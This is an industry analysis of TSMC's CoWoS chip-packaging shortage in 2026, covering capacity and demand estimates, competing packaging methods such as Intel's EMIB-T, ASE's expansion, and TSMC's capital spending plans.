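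CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with copper wires in layers of polymer. This avoids using a large piece of silicon, but the wires can't be as fine. CoWoS-L combines the two, using small silicon bridges where neighboring chips need the densest wiring, and copper wires in polymer elsewhere. A defect in a bridge costs little because TSMC can discard that small piece before assembling the package.

Epoch AI reports that CoWoS-L had lower yields when Nvidia adopted it for Blackwell, and that a change to one of the chip's masks fixed the problem by late 2024. CoWoS-L has since become the main version. Chan and colleagues expected it to make up about two-thirds of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, while DIGITIMES had forecast 75 percent.

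The next table uses estimates from Chan and colleagues. They divide each customer's wafers by CoWoS version but don't label every chip, so the versions in the table are inferred by matching wafer totals. For example, Nvidia's B300, the later Blackwell chip, and Rubin together need 650,000 wafers in 2026, exactly the amount of CoWoS-L they expect TSMC to supply to Nvidia.

| Chip | CoWoS version | HBM stacks | Packages per wafer |
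|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (the generation before Blackwell) | S | 6 | 27 |
| Nvidia B300 | L | 8 | 14 |
| Nvidia Rubin | L | 8 | 8 |
| AMD MI350 | S | 8 | 12 |
| AMD MI400 | L | 12 | 10 |
| Google TPU v7 | S | 8 | 16 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | R | 4 | 17 |
| Nvidia Vera (a CPU) | R | 0 | 23 |

Amazon's chip is the least certain entry because Epoch AI lists the Trainium family under CoWoS-S, but its data end in 2025, before most Trainium3 production.

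### How larger packages use up capacity

A lithography field measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimeters. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's gives an upper limit on how many fit, but the real number is lower because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle. The table also shows how many square interposers fit, ignoring the space lost to sawing.

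| Interposer size | Area (square mm) | Maximum by area | Squares that fit | Status, according to TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 fields | 2,831 | 24 | about 17 | Limit of CoWoS-S |
| 5.5 fields | 4,719 | 14 | 10 | In mass production in 2026 |
| 9.5 fields | 8,151 | 8 | 5 | Planned for 2027 |
| 14 fields | 12,012 | 5 | 3 | Planned for 2028 |

A square interposer with an area of 14 fields is about 110 mm on each side. Four of them would need a wafer at least 310 mm across, so a 300 mm wafer holds only three, though a longer, narrower shape could raise that to four. Larger square interposers also waste more of the wafer. Ten interposers of 5.5 fields use 55 fields of area, while three of 14 fields use only 42.

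The same effect already appears in the estimates for Nvidia. Chan and colleagues put TSMC's capacity at 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, enough for 980,000 B300s. They expected it to reach 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, enough for 960,000 Rubins. Capacity would grow by 71 percent, but TSMC could package slightly fewer accelerators.

In practice, TSMC was packaging both Rubin and B300 chips in 2026, so its output of accelerators could still rise. Each Rubin can also do more computation than a B300, so the number of packages is a poor measure of computing power. Both chips have two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so the improvement has to come from better processors and faster memory.

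Packages will keep growing because chip designers want more computing power than a new node can provide. TSMC plans a 14-field interposer with room for 20 processor chips and 20 HBM stacks in 2028, and a larger one with room for up to 24 HBM stacks in 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects the largest packages of 2029 to have 34 times the memory bandwidth of a 2024 package with eight stacks. Only part of that increase comes from tripling the number of stacks, and the rest comes from more connections per stack, faster signals and better wiring.

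### How much CoWoS capacity there is

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all figures are estimates from analysts or reports from its suppliers. The figures for the end of 2025 agree fairly well. Epoch AI uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, which includes Chan and colleagues' figure of 70,000.

For the end of 2026, Epoch AI gives 90,000 to 110,000 and Chan and colleagues give 120,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000. The figures for later years differ more. Chan and colleagues expected 165,000 at the end of 2027, but Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cited market talk of 200,000 or more. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028.

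Forecasts of CoWoS demand have tended to rise. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected worldwide demand to be 1 million wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026, Chan and colleagues had raised the bank's estimate to 1.48 million. The table shows how they divided it, including wafers that companies other than TSMC would process.

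| Customer | 2025 (thousand wafers) | 2026 (thousand wafers) | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 425 | 875 | 59% |
| Broadcom, mainly for Google's TPU | 85 | 290 | 20% |
| AMD, including its Xilinx business | 70 | 140 | 9% |
| Amazon and its design partner Alchip | 65 | 88 | 6% |
| MediaTek, for Google's TPU | 0 | 40 | 3% |
| Others | 45 | 46 | 3% |
| Total | 690 | 1,479 | 100% |

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are similar but a little lower for Nvidia, at about 377,000 wafers, or 59 percent of the total. Epoch AI works back from chip sales and inventories to the wafers needed, while Morgan Stanley's analysts ask companies in the supply chain. Because the methods differ, their agreement is more convincing than agreement among several news reports that may all get their information from the same suppliers.

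TSMC has almost no spare CoWoS capacity in 2026, based on available estimates. Chan and colleagues assign it about 1.2 million of the year's wafers. If its capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 120,000 wafers a month over the year, it could process about 1.14 million. The 1.2 million counts the wafers customers were likely to get, and they may have wanted more.

Nvidia's share of CoWoS wafers could fall in 2027 even as it buys more of them. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives analysts' projections that total demand will reach 2.7 million wafers, with Nvidia's share falling to 46 percent and AMD's rising to 20 percent. About half of AMD's 530,000 wafers would be for Venice, its new server CPU. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected the same change and linked it to demand for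 CPUs to run AI agents. These projections depend on TSMC and other packaging companies almost doubling their output in a year.

### Why packaging became a bottleneck again

CoWoS packaging was also in very short supply at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 percent of it in the fourth quarter and 99 percent in the next. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Other companies use CoWoS too, so the remainder wasn't all spare.

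Chiam and colleagues thought in March 2026 that TSMC was matching its CoWoS capacity to its supply of 3-nanometer wafers. If so, that may help explain why the shortage returned. TSMC found ways to make more 3-nanometer wafers at its existing plants, and each additional accelerator chip needed packaging. Rubin takes up more space on a CoWoS wafer than Blackwell, and server CPUs have also started to need the same packaging lines. Chan and colleagues expected Nvidia's Vera to need 90,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and AMD's Venice to need 50,000.

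When asked on TSMC's July earnings call about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging method, Wei welcomed it and said packaging was limiting his customers' growth. His statement is more credible than most remarks about strong demand because he would have had little reason to welcome a competitor if TSMC had capacity to spare. Chen reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply.

TSMC also can't relieve a packaging shortage by taking capacity from phone makers, as it might with 3-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. Nearly all CoWoS work was already for AI, so extra capacity for one accelerator usually has to come from another.

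Equipping a new packaging line takes most of a year, which is less time than it takes to build a leading-edge wafer factory. In July, Chen reported waits of at least seven to nine months for CoWoS equipment and said toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders. The shortage also affects the companies that supply substrates and packaging materials, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). TSMC can't finish a package without a substrate, even if it has enough machines.

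Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's two chief operating officers, said that the company's demand for equipment had reached 1.9 times its end-2025 level by July, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). The figure isn't limited to packaging, but it shows how difficult it was for toolmakers to plan their own production.

In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described supply chain reports of a possible rise, which TSMC had not confirmed. Even a 20% increase would probably do little to reduce demand. At Epoch AI's estimate of $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer and eight Rubins per wafer, packaging costs about $2,100 per accelerator. The increase would add about $425 to that, a small amount for an AI accelerator priced at tens of thousands of dollars.

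### The shortage of testers

Wei said in July that test machines were also in short supply, because some customers' products needed far more testing than before. TSMC was moving money between packaging, testing and other equipment as bottlenecks appeared, and he gave this as a reason for not publishing a separate packaging budget.

Chipmakers test accelerator parts at several stages. They check the processor chips before packaging, because one bad chip can ruin a package full of good ones, and then check the finished product. A larger package has more circuits and connections to check, and often needs more power and cooling during the test. If each test takes twice as long, a plant needs twice as many testers to ship the same number of packages. A shortage of testers can therefore delay accelerators after TSMC has made the wafers and assembled the packages.

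### Square panels, glass and stacked chips

Large rectangular packages fit poorly on round wafers, so TSMC is developing CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate), which uses rectangular panels. A panel 600 mm on each side would have about five times the area of a 300 mm wafer, but it could hold 25 square interposers of 14 fields each, compared with 15 on five wafers. The interposers would cover 83 percent of the panel, compared with 51 percent of each wafer.

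Panels require new equipment because TSMC's existing packaging machines handle round wafers, and a large thin panel also bends more easily. Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* that the first machines were due in mid-2026. In July, Wei said that a new packaging line, probably the one for CoPoS, needed about another year before it could make customers' products. The line is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage before the second half of 2027. In October, according to 张, Wei presented CoPoS mainly as a way to control the cost of future packages.

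Glass could help reduce bending. Today's package substrates are mostly made of resin and glass fiber, and they expand much more than silicon when heated. A solid glass core can match silicon's expansion more closely and stay flatter, which matters more as packages grow. A 9.5-field interposer already needs a substrate of 120 by 150 mm. But glass is brittle, and manufacturers have to make thousands of tiny holes in it without cracking it. TSMC could also use glass as a temporary support during production, which would be easier because the glass would not remain in the product.

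Laura Chen of Citigroup asked about these uses of glass on the July call. Wei said that most production still used CoWoS and that TSMC was working with substrate suppliers, but gave no date for glass.

Stacking processor chips saves interposer area without changing the wafer or the substrate. TSMC calls its method SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), and Chan and colleagues expected capacity to rise from 14,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 45,000 a year later. They expected actual production to be about a third lower in 2027, because SoIC equipment takes longer to qualify than CoWoS equipment. Heat also limits stacking. The lower chip is harder to cool, so many designs use it for memory rather than for a second processor.

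## Packaging work going to Intel and Taiwanese firms

TSMC or its customer can give some of the CoWoS packaging steps to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), such as ASE in Taiwan. The customer can also move work away from TSMC by redesigning its package for another method, such as Intel's EMIB-T. Analysts expected companies other than TSMC to process just under a fifth of CoWoS wafers in 2026. EMIB-T probably added very little to the work done outside TSMC that year, because Intel's customers planned to start large-scale production in 2027.

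### Which CoWoS steps other companies do

TSMC keeps most of the "chip on wafer" stage of CoWoS in-house, in which machines attach the chips to the interposers, because this stage needs the most precise alignment. The later "on substrate" stage is easier to outsource because it is closer to what OSATs have done for decades with ordinary processors.

ASE Technology Holding, the world's largest OSAT, does this work through ASE and SPIL, a former rival that joined the group in 2018. Both also test chips and can do the chip-on-wafer stage if another company supplies the interposers. ASE sells its own method, FOCoS-Bridge, which uses small silicon bridges much as CoWoS-L does.

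Outsourcing the second stage frees floor space, engineers and money that TSMC can put into the first stage, though it doesn't directly raise output if the first stage is the bottleneck. The customer keeps its existing package design, so this is the quicker of the two ways to get more packages.

### ASE's revenue and spending

ASE reports this business as LEAP (Leading-Edge Advanced Packaging), which includes testing. The next table shows how its forecasts rose.

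| Year | Earlier forecasts (US$ billion) | Later forecast (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 2.6, then about 3.2 | More than 3.5 |
| 2027 | 5.5 | At least 7.5 |

The first two figures come from *ASE's advanced packaging and testing revenue to rise by US$1 billion*, by Wang and Kuo, which reported in late 2025 that ASE expected $1.6 billion for that year and $1 billion more in 2026. The investment research firm Zacks later reported that ASE had raised its 2026 forecast by 10 percent to more than $3.5 billion, which implies an earlier forecast of about $3.2 billion. The 2027 forecasts come from TrendForce.

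TrendForce also says that LEAP revenue had "already exceeded" the $3.5 billion target for 2026. This probably means that ASE expected full-year revenue to beat the target. The same report describes $7.5 billion as double the 2026 level, which would put 2026 revenue at about $3.75 billion.

ASE's wider results show the same trend. Chief operating officer Tien Wu said on the second-quarter call that revenue from assembly, testing and materials, measured in US dollars, grew 35 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript, *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Total revenue, which includes a slower-growing electronics assembly business, rose 24 percent.

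To meet its targets, ASE raised its 2026 capital budget twice, from $8.5 billion to a record $10.5 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *ASE lifts 2026 capex to record US$10.5 billion*. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its own budget, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and other items. ASE was investing about as much as TSMC in this part of the industry, although ASE's budget also covers packaging for phones, cars and other ordinary products. TrendForce reports that ASE had 13 new factories and eight expansions under way.

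Much of the money goes to testing. Zacks reports that ASE added $600 million for machinery, a large part of it for wafer sort, which tests each chip before the wafer is cut. ASE planned to install the machines in the fourth quarter to support growth in 2027. Chief financial officer Joseph Tung said ASE had already raised its 2025 spending mainly for the same kind of equipment (Lapedus, *Q3 '25 Packaging/Test Earnings*). This fits Wei's remark in July that testers were scarce. The spending on testing also means that LEAP revenue can grow faster than the number of packages ASE assembles.

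### Amkor, Powertech and other firms

Amkor, the largest American provider of outsourced chip packaging and testing, matters mainly because it is building a plant in Peoria, Arizona, near TSMC's factories in Phoenix. In October 2024 it agreed to package and test chips for TSMC there. Without local packaging, many wafers from Phoenix have to cross the Pacific before they become finished products. When Amkor broke ground in October 2025, it planned to start production in early 2028, too late to ease the 2026 shortage.

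Amkor also works with Intel, which announced their packaging partnership in April 2025. A customer that switches from TSMC to Intel's packaging method could therefore have its chips packaged in a plant that also does CoWoS work.

Powertech, a Taiwanese company best known for packaging memory, has developed a method that uses rectangular panels, as TSMC's planned CoPoS does. Each panel measures 510 by 515 mm and has about 3.7 times the area of a 300 mm wafer. But customers have to approve a new package design before Powertech can use the method for their accelerators, so it is a longer-term alternative to CoWoS rather than a way to finish TSMC's existing orders.

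King Yuan Electronics, also in Taiwan, concentrates on testing. It can't package chips, but it can increase shipments when packaged chips are waiting to be tested.

### How EMIB-T works

EMIB stands for Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge. Intel buries small pieces of silicon in the substrate wherever neighboring chips need dense wiring between them, so the package doesn't need an interposer.

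1. A substrate maker builds up layers of resin and copper, leaving a shallow cavity for each bridge.
2. Machines place the bridges in the cavities and cover them with more layers, including tiny copper connections to the bridges below.
3. Machines mount the processors and HBM stacks. Closely spaced bumps near the edges of the chips connect to the bridges, while larger bumps elsewhere connect to the substrate.
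4. Data passes from one chip to the next through a bridge. Most of the power comes up through the substrate.

The original bridges carried signals only sideways, so power for the part of a chip above a bridge had to go around it. The "T" stands for through-silicon vias, copper-filled holes that run vertically through the bridge. HardverFokusz.hu's *Szorosabb együttműködésre lép a Microsoft és az Intel* (2026) explains that these let power travel straight up. The shorter path loses less voltage, which is particularly useful for HBM4 because its many connections switch at high speed.

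EMIB-T needs far less silicon than a full interposer. A package with two processors and eight HBM stacks needs at least nine bridges, one between the processors and one for each stack. If each bridge measured 40 square millimeters, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would total 360 square millimeters, about 8 percent of the area of a 5.5-field interposer.

CoWoS-L is closer to EMIB-T because it also uses small bridges, but its interposer is still made on a round wafer, which fits only about five square interposers of 9.5 fields. EMIB-T skips that wafer step. A typical substrate panel of about 510 by 515 mm has room for 16 packages that are 120 mm square. CoWoS also needs a substrate, so EMIB-T eliminates the scarce interposer without adding another scarce part.

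In early December 2026, Intel said it had begun producing the first batches of a package about 120 mm on each side, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). GeekRadar gives its size as nine reticles. If that refers to the area available for chips and memory, it is about 7,700 square millimeters, or just over half of the package. TSMC's largest interposer in mass production in 2026 is 5.5 reticles, and the company plans one of 9.5 reticles for 2027.

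Intel has also tested the package with HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so during a memory shortage a customer can buy from whichever supplier has stacks available.

*Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel presented designs at an engineering conference earlier in the year with more than ten reticles of chips and HBM4E running at over 12 gigabits a second per wire. At 12 gigabits, a stack with 2,048 data wires would deliver about 3.1 terabytes a second, compared with about 2.8 for the memory Nvidia wanted for Rubin. *Intel takes aim at TSMC's CoWoS lead with EMIB-T* (Wang, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis review of the conference, which found that packages themselves were starting to reach their limits. These engineering results don't show how many packages Intel can make each month.

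### What makes EMIB-T difficult

Warping is already a problem for large CoWoS packages, and it also affects EMIB-T, which puts silicon both inside the substrate and on top of it. Glass could reduce the warping, and Intel announced work on glass-based packaging with the Chinese company Lens Technology, according to *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026).

EMIB-T also moves much of the difficult work from the interposer to the substrate. Moving a package from CoWoS to EMIB-T saves interposer capacity but not substrates, which were already in short supply. In prepared remarks in July, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the industry was severely short of substrates, leading-edge wafers and memory (Intel, 2026). Chief financial officer David Zinsner said Intel was "actively securing" substrates.

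Every bridge and every extra chip adds a chance of failure. Substrate makers can catch many faults before the chips are attached, so those faults cost relatively little. Tan said that yield and reliability were "hitting targets", but Intel didn't publish the targets. GeekRadar notes that Intel still has to prove it can assemble the packages in large numbers.

Customers also have to redesign their products for Intel's packaging. Engineers have to line up the processor's bumps with Intel's bridges, rework the power supply, check the signals and plan the cooling. They then build test packages and put them through months of heating, cooling and electrical tests. This is easier than moving to another foundry's process, since the transistors can stay the same, but it takes too long to help a product that is already waiting for CoWoS capacity.

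Intel has used EMIB in its server processors and GPUs and in Altera's programmable chips, so it has years of production experience with the basic method. But Schilling (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, reports that Intel is turning away from EMIB for its CPUs while it has high hopes for it as a foundry service. This could leave more capacity for outside customers, but Intel would have fewer of its own products in which to find problems.

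### Orders, revenue and customers at Intel

Intel has been enthusiastic about packaging orders but has given few numbers. In its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intel named packaging, its CPUs and its factories as its three strategic assets. In July, Tan said the EMIB-T backlog was growing and that Intel was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027. Zinsner called advanced packaging a multibillion-dollar annual opportunity in the "not-too-distant future".

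Intel was still some way from having a large packaging business with outside customers. Its foundry division had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but only $293 million came from outside customers, and that covered everything they bought, including wafers. Even a packaging business of $2 billion a year would bring in $500 million a quarter, far more than that total.

Intel's foundry revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the third quarter. Blackwood reports that Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company total, which suggests that roughly $400 million came from outside customers. The foundry division lost $1.9 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*), down from $2.1 billion in the second quarter.

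By early December, Microsoft was the only major customer that had publicly committed to EMIB. Intel (2026) announced on November 18 that the two companies were expanding their work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure* describes a long-term agreement in which Microsoft will use EMIB for its own Azure chips and secure several years' supply of Intel's Xeon server processors.

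The agreement confirms Microsoft as a customer for Intel's packaging, but the companies gave no contract value, purchase volume or expected revenue, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). Reports differ on which products it covers. HardverFokusz.hu says the change affects Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator and Cobalt 200 CPU, as well as the next generation. But 金融界 reports that Maia 200 already uses CoWoS-S, so the agreement more likely applies to later chips.

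Analysts have also linked Google's TPU and Meta's MTIA accelerator to EMIB since late 2025, but neither company is confirmed as a customer. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) describes Microsoft as the first company to commit publicly to the technology. Tan's growing backlog suggests that there are other customers, but a company can evaluate a package, or even pay for test versions, and still choose CoWoS for its final product.

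Intel is adding capacity for them. Schilling reports in *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* that Intel's roadmap includes an expansion in Malaysia and optical connections, which send data as light.

### How much of the shortage outside capacity covers

Chan and colleagues expected customers to use 1.48 million CoWoS wafers in 2026. They assigned about 1.2 million to TSMC, which leaves about 280,000, or 19 percent, for other companies. That figure probably doesn't count wafers for which TSMC does the first stage and an OSAT only the second, so it understates how much of the work other companies do.

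The share of the shortage that outside companies would fill is harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't publish unmet demand for packaging. If demand is 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC can package, the range Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested for its leading-edge wafers, the gap would be 360,000 to 600,000 wafers. Outside companies would fill between about half and three-quarters of that gap. If demand were twice TSMC's supply, they would fill less than a quarter.

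Intel's contribution in 2026 was much smaller. At Epoch AI's estimate of $17,000 to process a CoWoS-L wafer, Intel's $293 million in external foundry revenue would pay for about 17,000 wafers a quarter, less than 5 percent of the roughly 370,000 customers were expected to use in an average quarter. Intel's actual share must be lower, because some of the revenue came from other work and EMIB-T was not yet in high-volume production.

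If demand reaches the 2.7 million wafers that analysts projected for 2027, outside companies would need to package 800,000 to 1 million of them, around three times as many as in 2026. TSMC's own plants could process about 1.7 million to 1.9 million, depending on which estimate of its expansion is right.

ASE expects its LEAP revenue to double. If all outside CoWoS capacity also doubled, it would reach about 560,000 wafers. This would leave a gap of roughly 220,000 to 430,000 wafers, equal to 1.8 million to 3.4 million packages the size of Nvidia's Rubin. EMIB-T could help fill this gap by moving some products off CoWoS. The estimate is rough because it uses revenue as a proxy for wafers, and some of the projected demand may never turn into orders.

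### Why Wei welcomed the competition

Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked on TSMC's July call how the company would respond as EMIB-T gained customers. Wei said he hoped it would succeed and take over some of TSMC's packaging work. More packaging elsewhere would let customers buy more wafers, which make up most of TSMC's business. When Lai asked what would happen if customers had trouble with EMIB-T, Wei said TSMC would do whatever it could to help them.

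His reasoning is sound while TSMC's packaging lines are full. If Intel packages an accelerator that would otherwise have waited, TSMC sells the processor wafers sooner and loses no packaging revenue. But once TSMC has spare capacity, it loses about $2,100 on each Rubin-sized accelerator that another company packages.

Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether competition could reduce the value TSMC adds across wafers and packaging. The potential loss is significant but limited. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI chip designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025. That equals about 7 percent of TSMC's revenue that year, and some of it went to other companies.

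TSMC's head of investor relations, Jeff Su, restated Liu's question more broadly, asking whether competitors could use packaging to win wafer orders. Wei replied that packaging and wafers were "two different things". If they were the same, he said, ASE would also become a competitor in wafers.

The comparison with ASE is weak because Intel, unlike ASE, runs leading-edge wafer factories and wants to sell both wafer manufacturing and packaging. Tan said in July that Intel aimed to become a "world-class wafer and packaging foundry business". A packaging order would let a customer's engineers see how Intel handles designs, delivery dates and mistakes before they trust it to make a processor. Wei listed technology, manufacturing and customer trust as the three things that win foundry business.

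### Whether packaging customers are moving their wafers

Microsoft's choices are the best test of Wei's view so far, and they mostly support it. Its Maia 300 accelerator, released in October 2026, has compute chips made on TSMC's N2P process, a version of the 2-nanometer node, according to 金融界. A month later, Microsoft chose Intel to package some of its chips, evidently without having to give up TSMC's wafers.

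Microsoft's dealings with Intel also don't fit a simple path from packaging to wafers. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it planned to make a chip on Intel's 18A process, well before it announced the EMIB agreement, yet it still used TSMC for its newest accelerator.

The Xeon part of the deal is less favorable to TSMC. Microsoft will buy server processors that Intel designs and largely manufactures itself, and each one could replace a CPU that TSMC would have made for AMD or Microsoft. Xeon was in high demand anyway, so packaging may not have led to those purchases, but Intel can offer packaging and processors in the same negotiation.

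Intel's other results show few wafer orders moving to it. Its external foundry revenue in the second quarter was less than 1 percent of TSMC's. Blackwood found no new outside customer in the third-quarter results for high-volume production on 14A, Intel's next major process, and Hsiao describes Intel's external customer programs as unfinished.

Intel's process technology is improving, however. Shilov reports that 18A yields had reached 70 percent by November, and Intel released a nearly final version of its 14A design kit in October. Customers need the kit, which describes what the factory can make, for detailed design work. Intel plans to start high-volume production on 14A in 2028, so a packaging customer that chose the process in 2026 or 2027 would probably keep buying most of its wafers from TSMC until then.

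## What TSMC is spending on new factories

TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. It can pay for this from the cash its business generates. Most of the new capacity won't produce chips until 2028 or 2029, so TSMC has to estimate years ahead how many AI chips its customers will want, and it could be wrong. Most of its leading-edge capacity will remain in Taiwan.

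### How the 2026 budget grew

TSMC first gave its 2026 capital budget in January, on its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It raised both the budget and its revenue forecast in April and again in July.

| Date | Capital budget for 2026 (US$ billion) | Forecast revenue growth for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | 52–56 | Close to 30% |
| April 16 | Near the top of 52–56 | Above 30% |
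| July 16 | 60–64 | Slightly above 40% |
| October 15 | 60–64 | About 44% |

In both its January and July budgets, TSMC assigned 70 to 80 percent of the money to advanced nodes, or $42 billion to $51 billion of the July budget. About 10 percent was for specialty technologies, which include processes for image sensors and car chips. The remaining 10 to 20 percent was for packaging, testing, masks and other items.

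Wei attributed the July increase mainly to rising demand and partly to higher tool prices, but he didn't say how much each contributed. If prices had risen by 5 percent on average (an invented figure), they would have added $2.8 billion to TSMC's April forecast of $56 billion, almost half of the increase to July's midpoint of $62 billion. Morningstar, an investment research firm, attributes the increase to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027, which fits Wei's main reason.

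Newer nodes also need more equipment for the same output. Huang said in January that adding capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nanometers than at 3, and will cost even more for A14. A 50 percent larger budget therefore buys less than 50 percent more capacity.

TSMC kept its capital spending budget unchanged in October while raising its revenue forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Revenue in 2026 comes from plants TSMC already has, so the unchanged budget isn't a sign of weaker confidence. With equipment in short supply, the company would also probably have struggled to spend much more before the end of the year.

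### Spending compared with cash and revenue

TSMC spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first three quarters of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. The table compares this with its revenue and operating cash flow, which is the cash left from its business before this spending.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure (US$ billion) | Share of revenue | Capital expenditure (NT$ billion) | Operating cash flow (NT$ billion) | Share of cash flow |
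|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.1 | 31% | 351 | 699 | 50% |
| Second | 15.7 | 39% | 496 | 783 | 63% |
| Third | 13.8 | 30% | 443 | 920 | 48% |
| Total | 40.6 | 33% | 1,290 | 2,402 | 54% |

To reach its budget, TSMC has to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion in the fourth quarter. Even the lower figure is 24 percent more than it spent in the second quarter, its highest quarterly spending so far in 2026. The fourth quarter would account for 32 to 37 percent of the year's spending, compared with 28 percent in 2025. If TSMC falls short, late machine deliveries would be a more likely cause than a sudden loss of confidence, since the company repeated the budget two weeks into the quarter.

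TSMC should be able to fund its remaining spending without difficulty. At the exchange rate it assumed for the quarter, that spending is between NT$617 billion and NT$744 billion, well below the third quarter's operating cash flow. Its cash and marketable securities also grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion at the end of September, even after it paid for new factories and dividends.

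TSMC is spending far more than before, but only a slightly larger share of its revenue. The full-year budget equals 34 to 36 percent of the revenue TSMC forecast in October, compared with about 33 percent in both 2024 and 2025. *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, by techsoda, puts the share at around 30 percent over the past three years.

In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether capital expenditure would grow faster than revenue. Huang said that revenue had grown faster in the past few years and would continue to do so if TSMC did its job well. In 2026, spending will probably grow faster, rising 47 to 56 percent while revenue rises about 44 percent. Huang was talking about several years, so he could still be right, but only if revenue grows strongly later in the decade.

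### Spending after 2026

TSMC has repeatedly declined to say how much it will spend after 2026. Analysts keep asking because in 2021 it gave a three-year forecast of $100 billion. Its later totals imply that it spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023, close to its forecast.

For 2026 to 2028, TSMC says only that it will spend significantly more than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. For 2027, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. If TSMC spent the midpoint of its 2026 budget and the survey average in 2027, its two-year total would be $137 billion. It would then need to spend only $63 billion in 2028 to reach the three-year total of $200 billion that Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs suggested in January.

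### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC assesses demand both top-down and bottom-up. A top-down forecast starts with demand across the whole market, such as how much computing AI will need, and estimates how many wafers that requires. A bottom-up forecast starts with the products each customer plans to sell. TSMC knows a good deal about those plans because customers now begin working with it at least two to three years before a chip goes into production.

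Wei's remark that "all the truth together is not a truth" applies to optimism as well as to double-counted orders. He said a chief executive's job is to be aggressive and admitted that TSMC's own estimate "might not be correct."

Wei also talks to the cloud companies that buy most of the accelerators. In January, he said he had spent three or four months asking all of them whether their demand was real. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one said AI had brought more users to its social media and software. Wei checked their finances and concluded that they were "very rich".

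He then asked the cloud companies about electricity. They told him they had started planning their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. TSMC also looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems itself, and later in the year it began checking the progress of data centers.

These checks are good evidence about the next year or two, because they can show that a buyer has money, a building and a power connection, and so is unlikely to leave chips in a warehouse. They are much weaker evidence about 2028 and 2029, when AI services will have to earn enough to justify another round of purchases. Cloud companies also have a reason to encourage TSMC to build too much, because they benefit from plentiful supply while TSMC bears most of the cost of an idle factory.

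Wei has given different answers about whether competition affects the plan. In April, he told Lin that TSMC built capacity to meet its customers' demand, not in response to its competitors. In July, when Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked a similar question, Wei said that TSMC "definitely" considered the competition. By October, he was saying TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, according to 张. Customers' interest in Intel and Samsung may have made a long shortage seem riskier to TSMC, though Wei didn't give that as a reason for the larger budget.

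### The risk of building too much

In January, Hariharan asked Wei about fears of an AI bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei said, adding that investing $52 billion to $56 billion without enough care would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

The spending is risky because it takes years to increase output. Wei said the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to production in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with most of the new supply coming in 2028 and 2029. If demand falls in 2028, TSMC will have spent two more years' budgets before it finds out.

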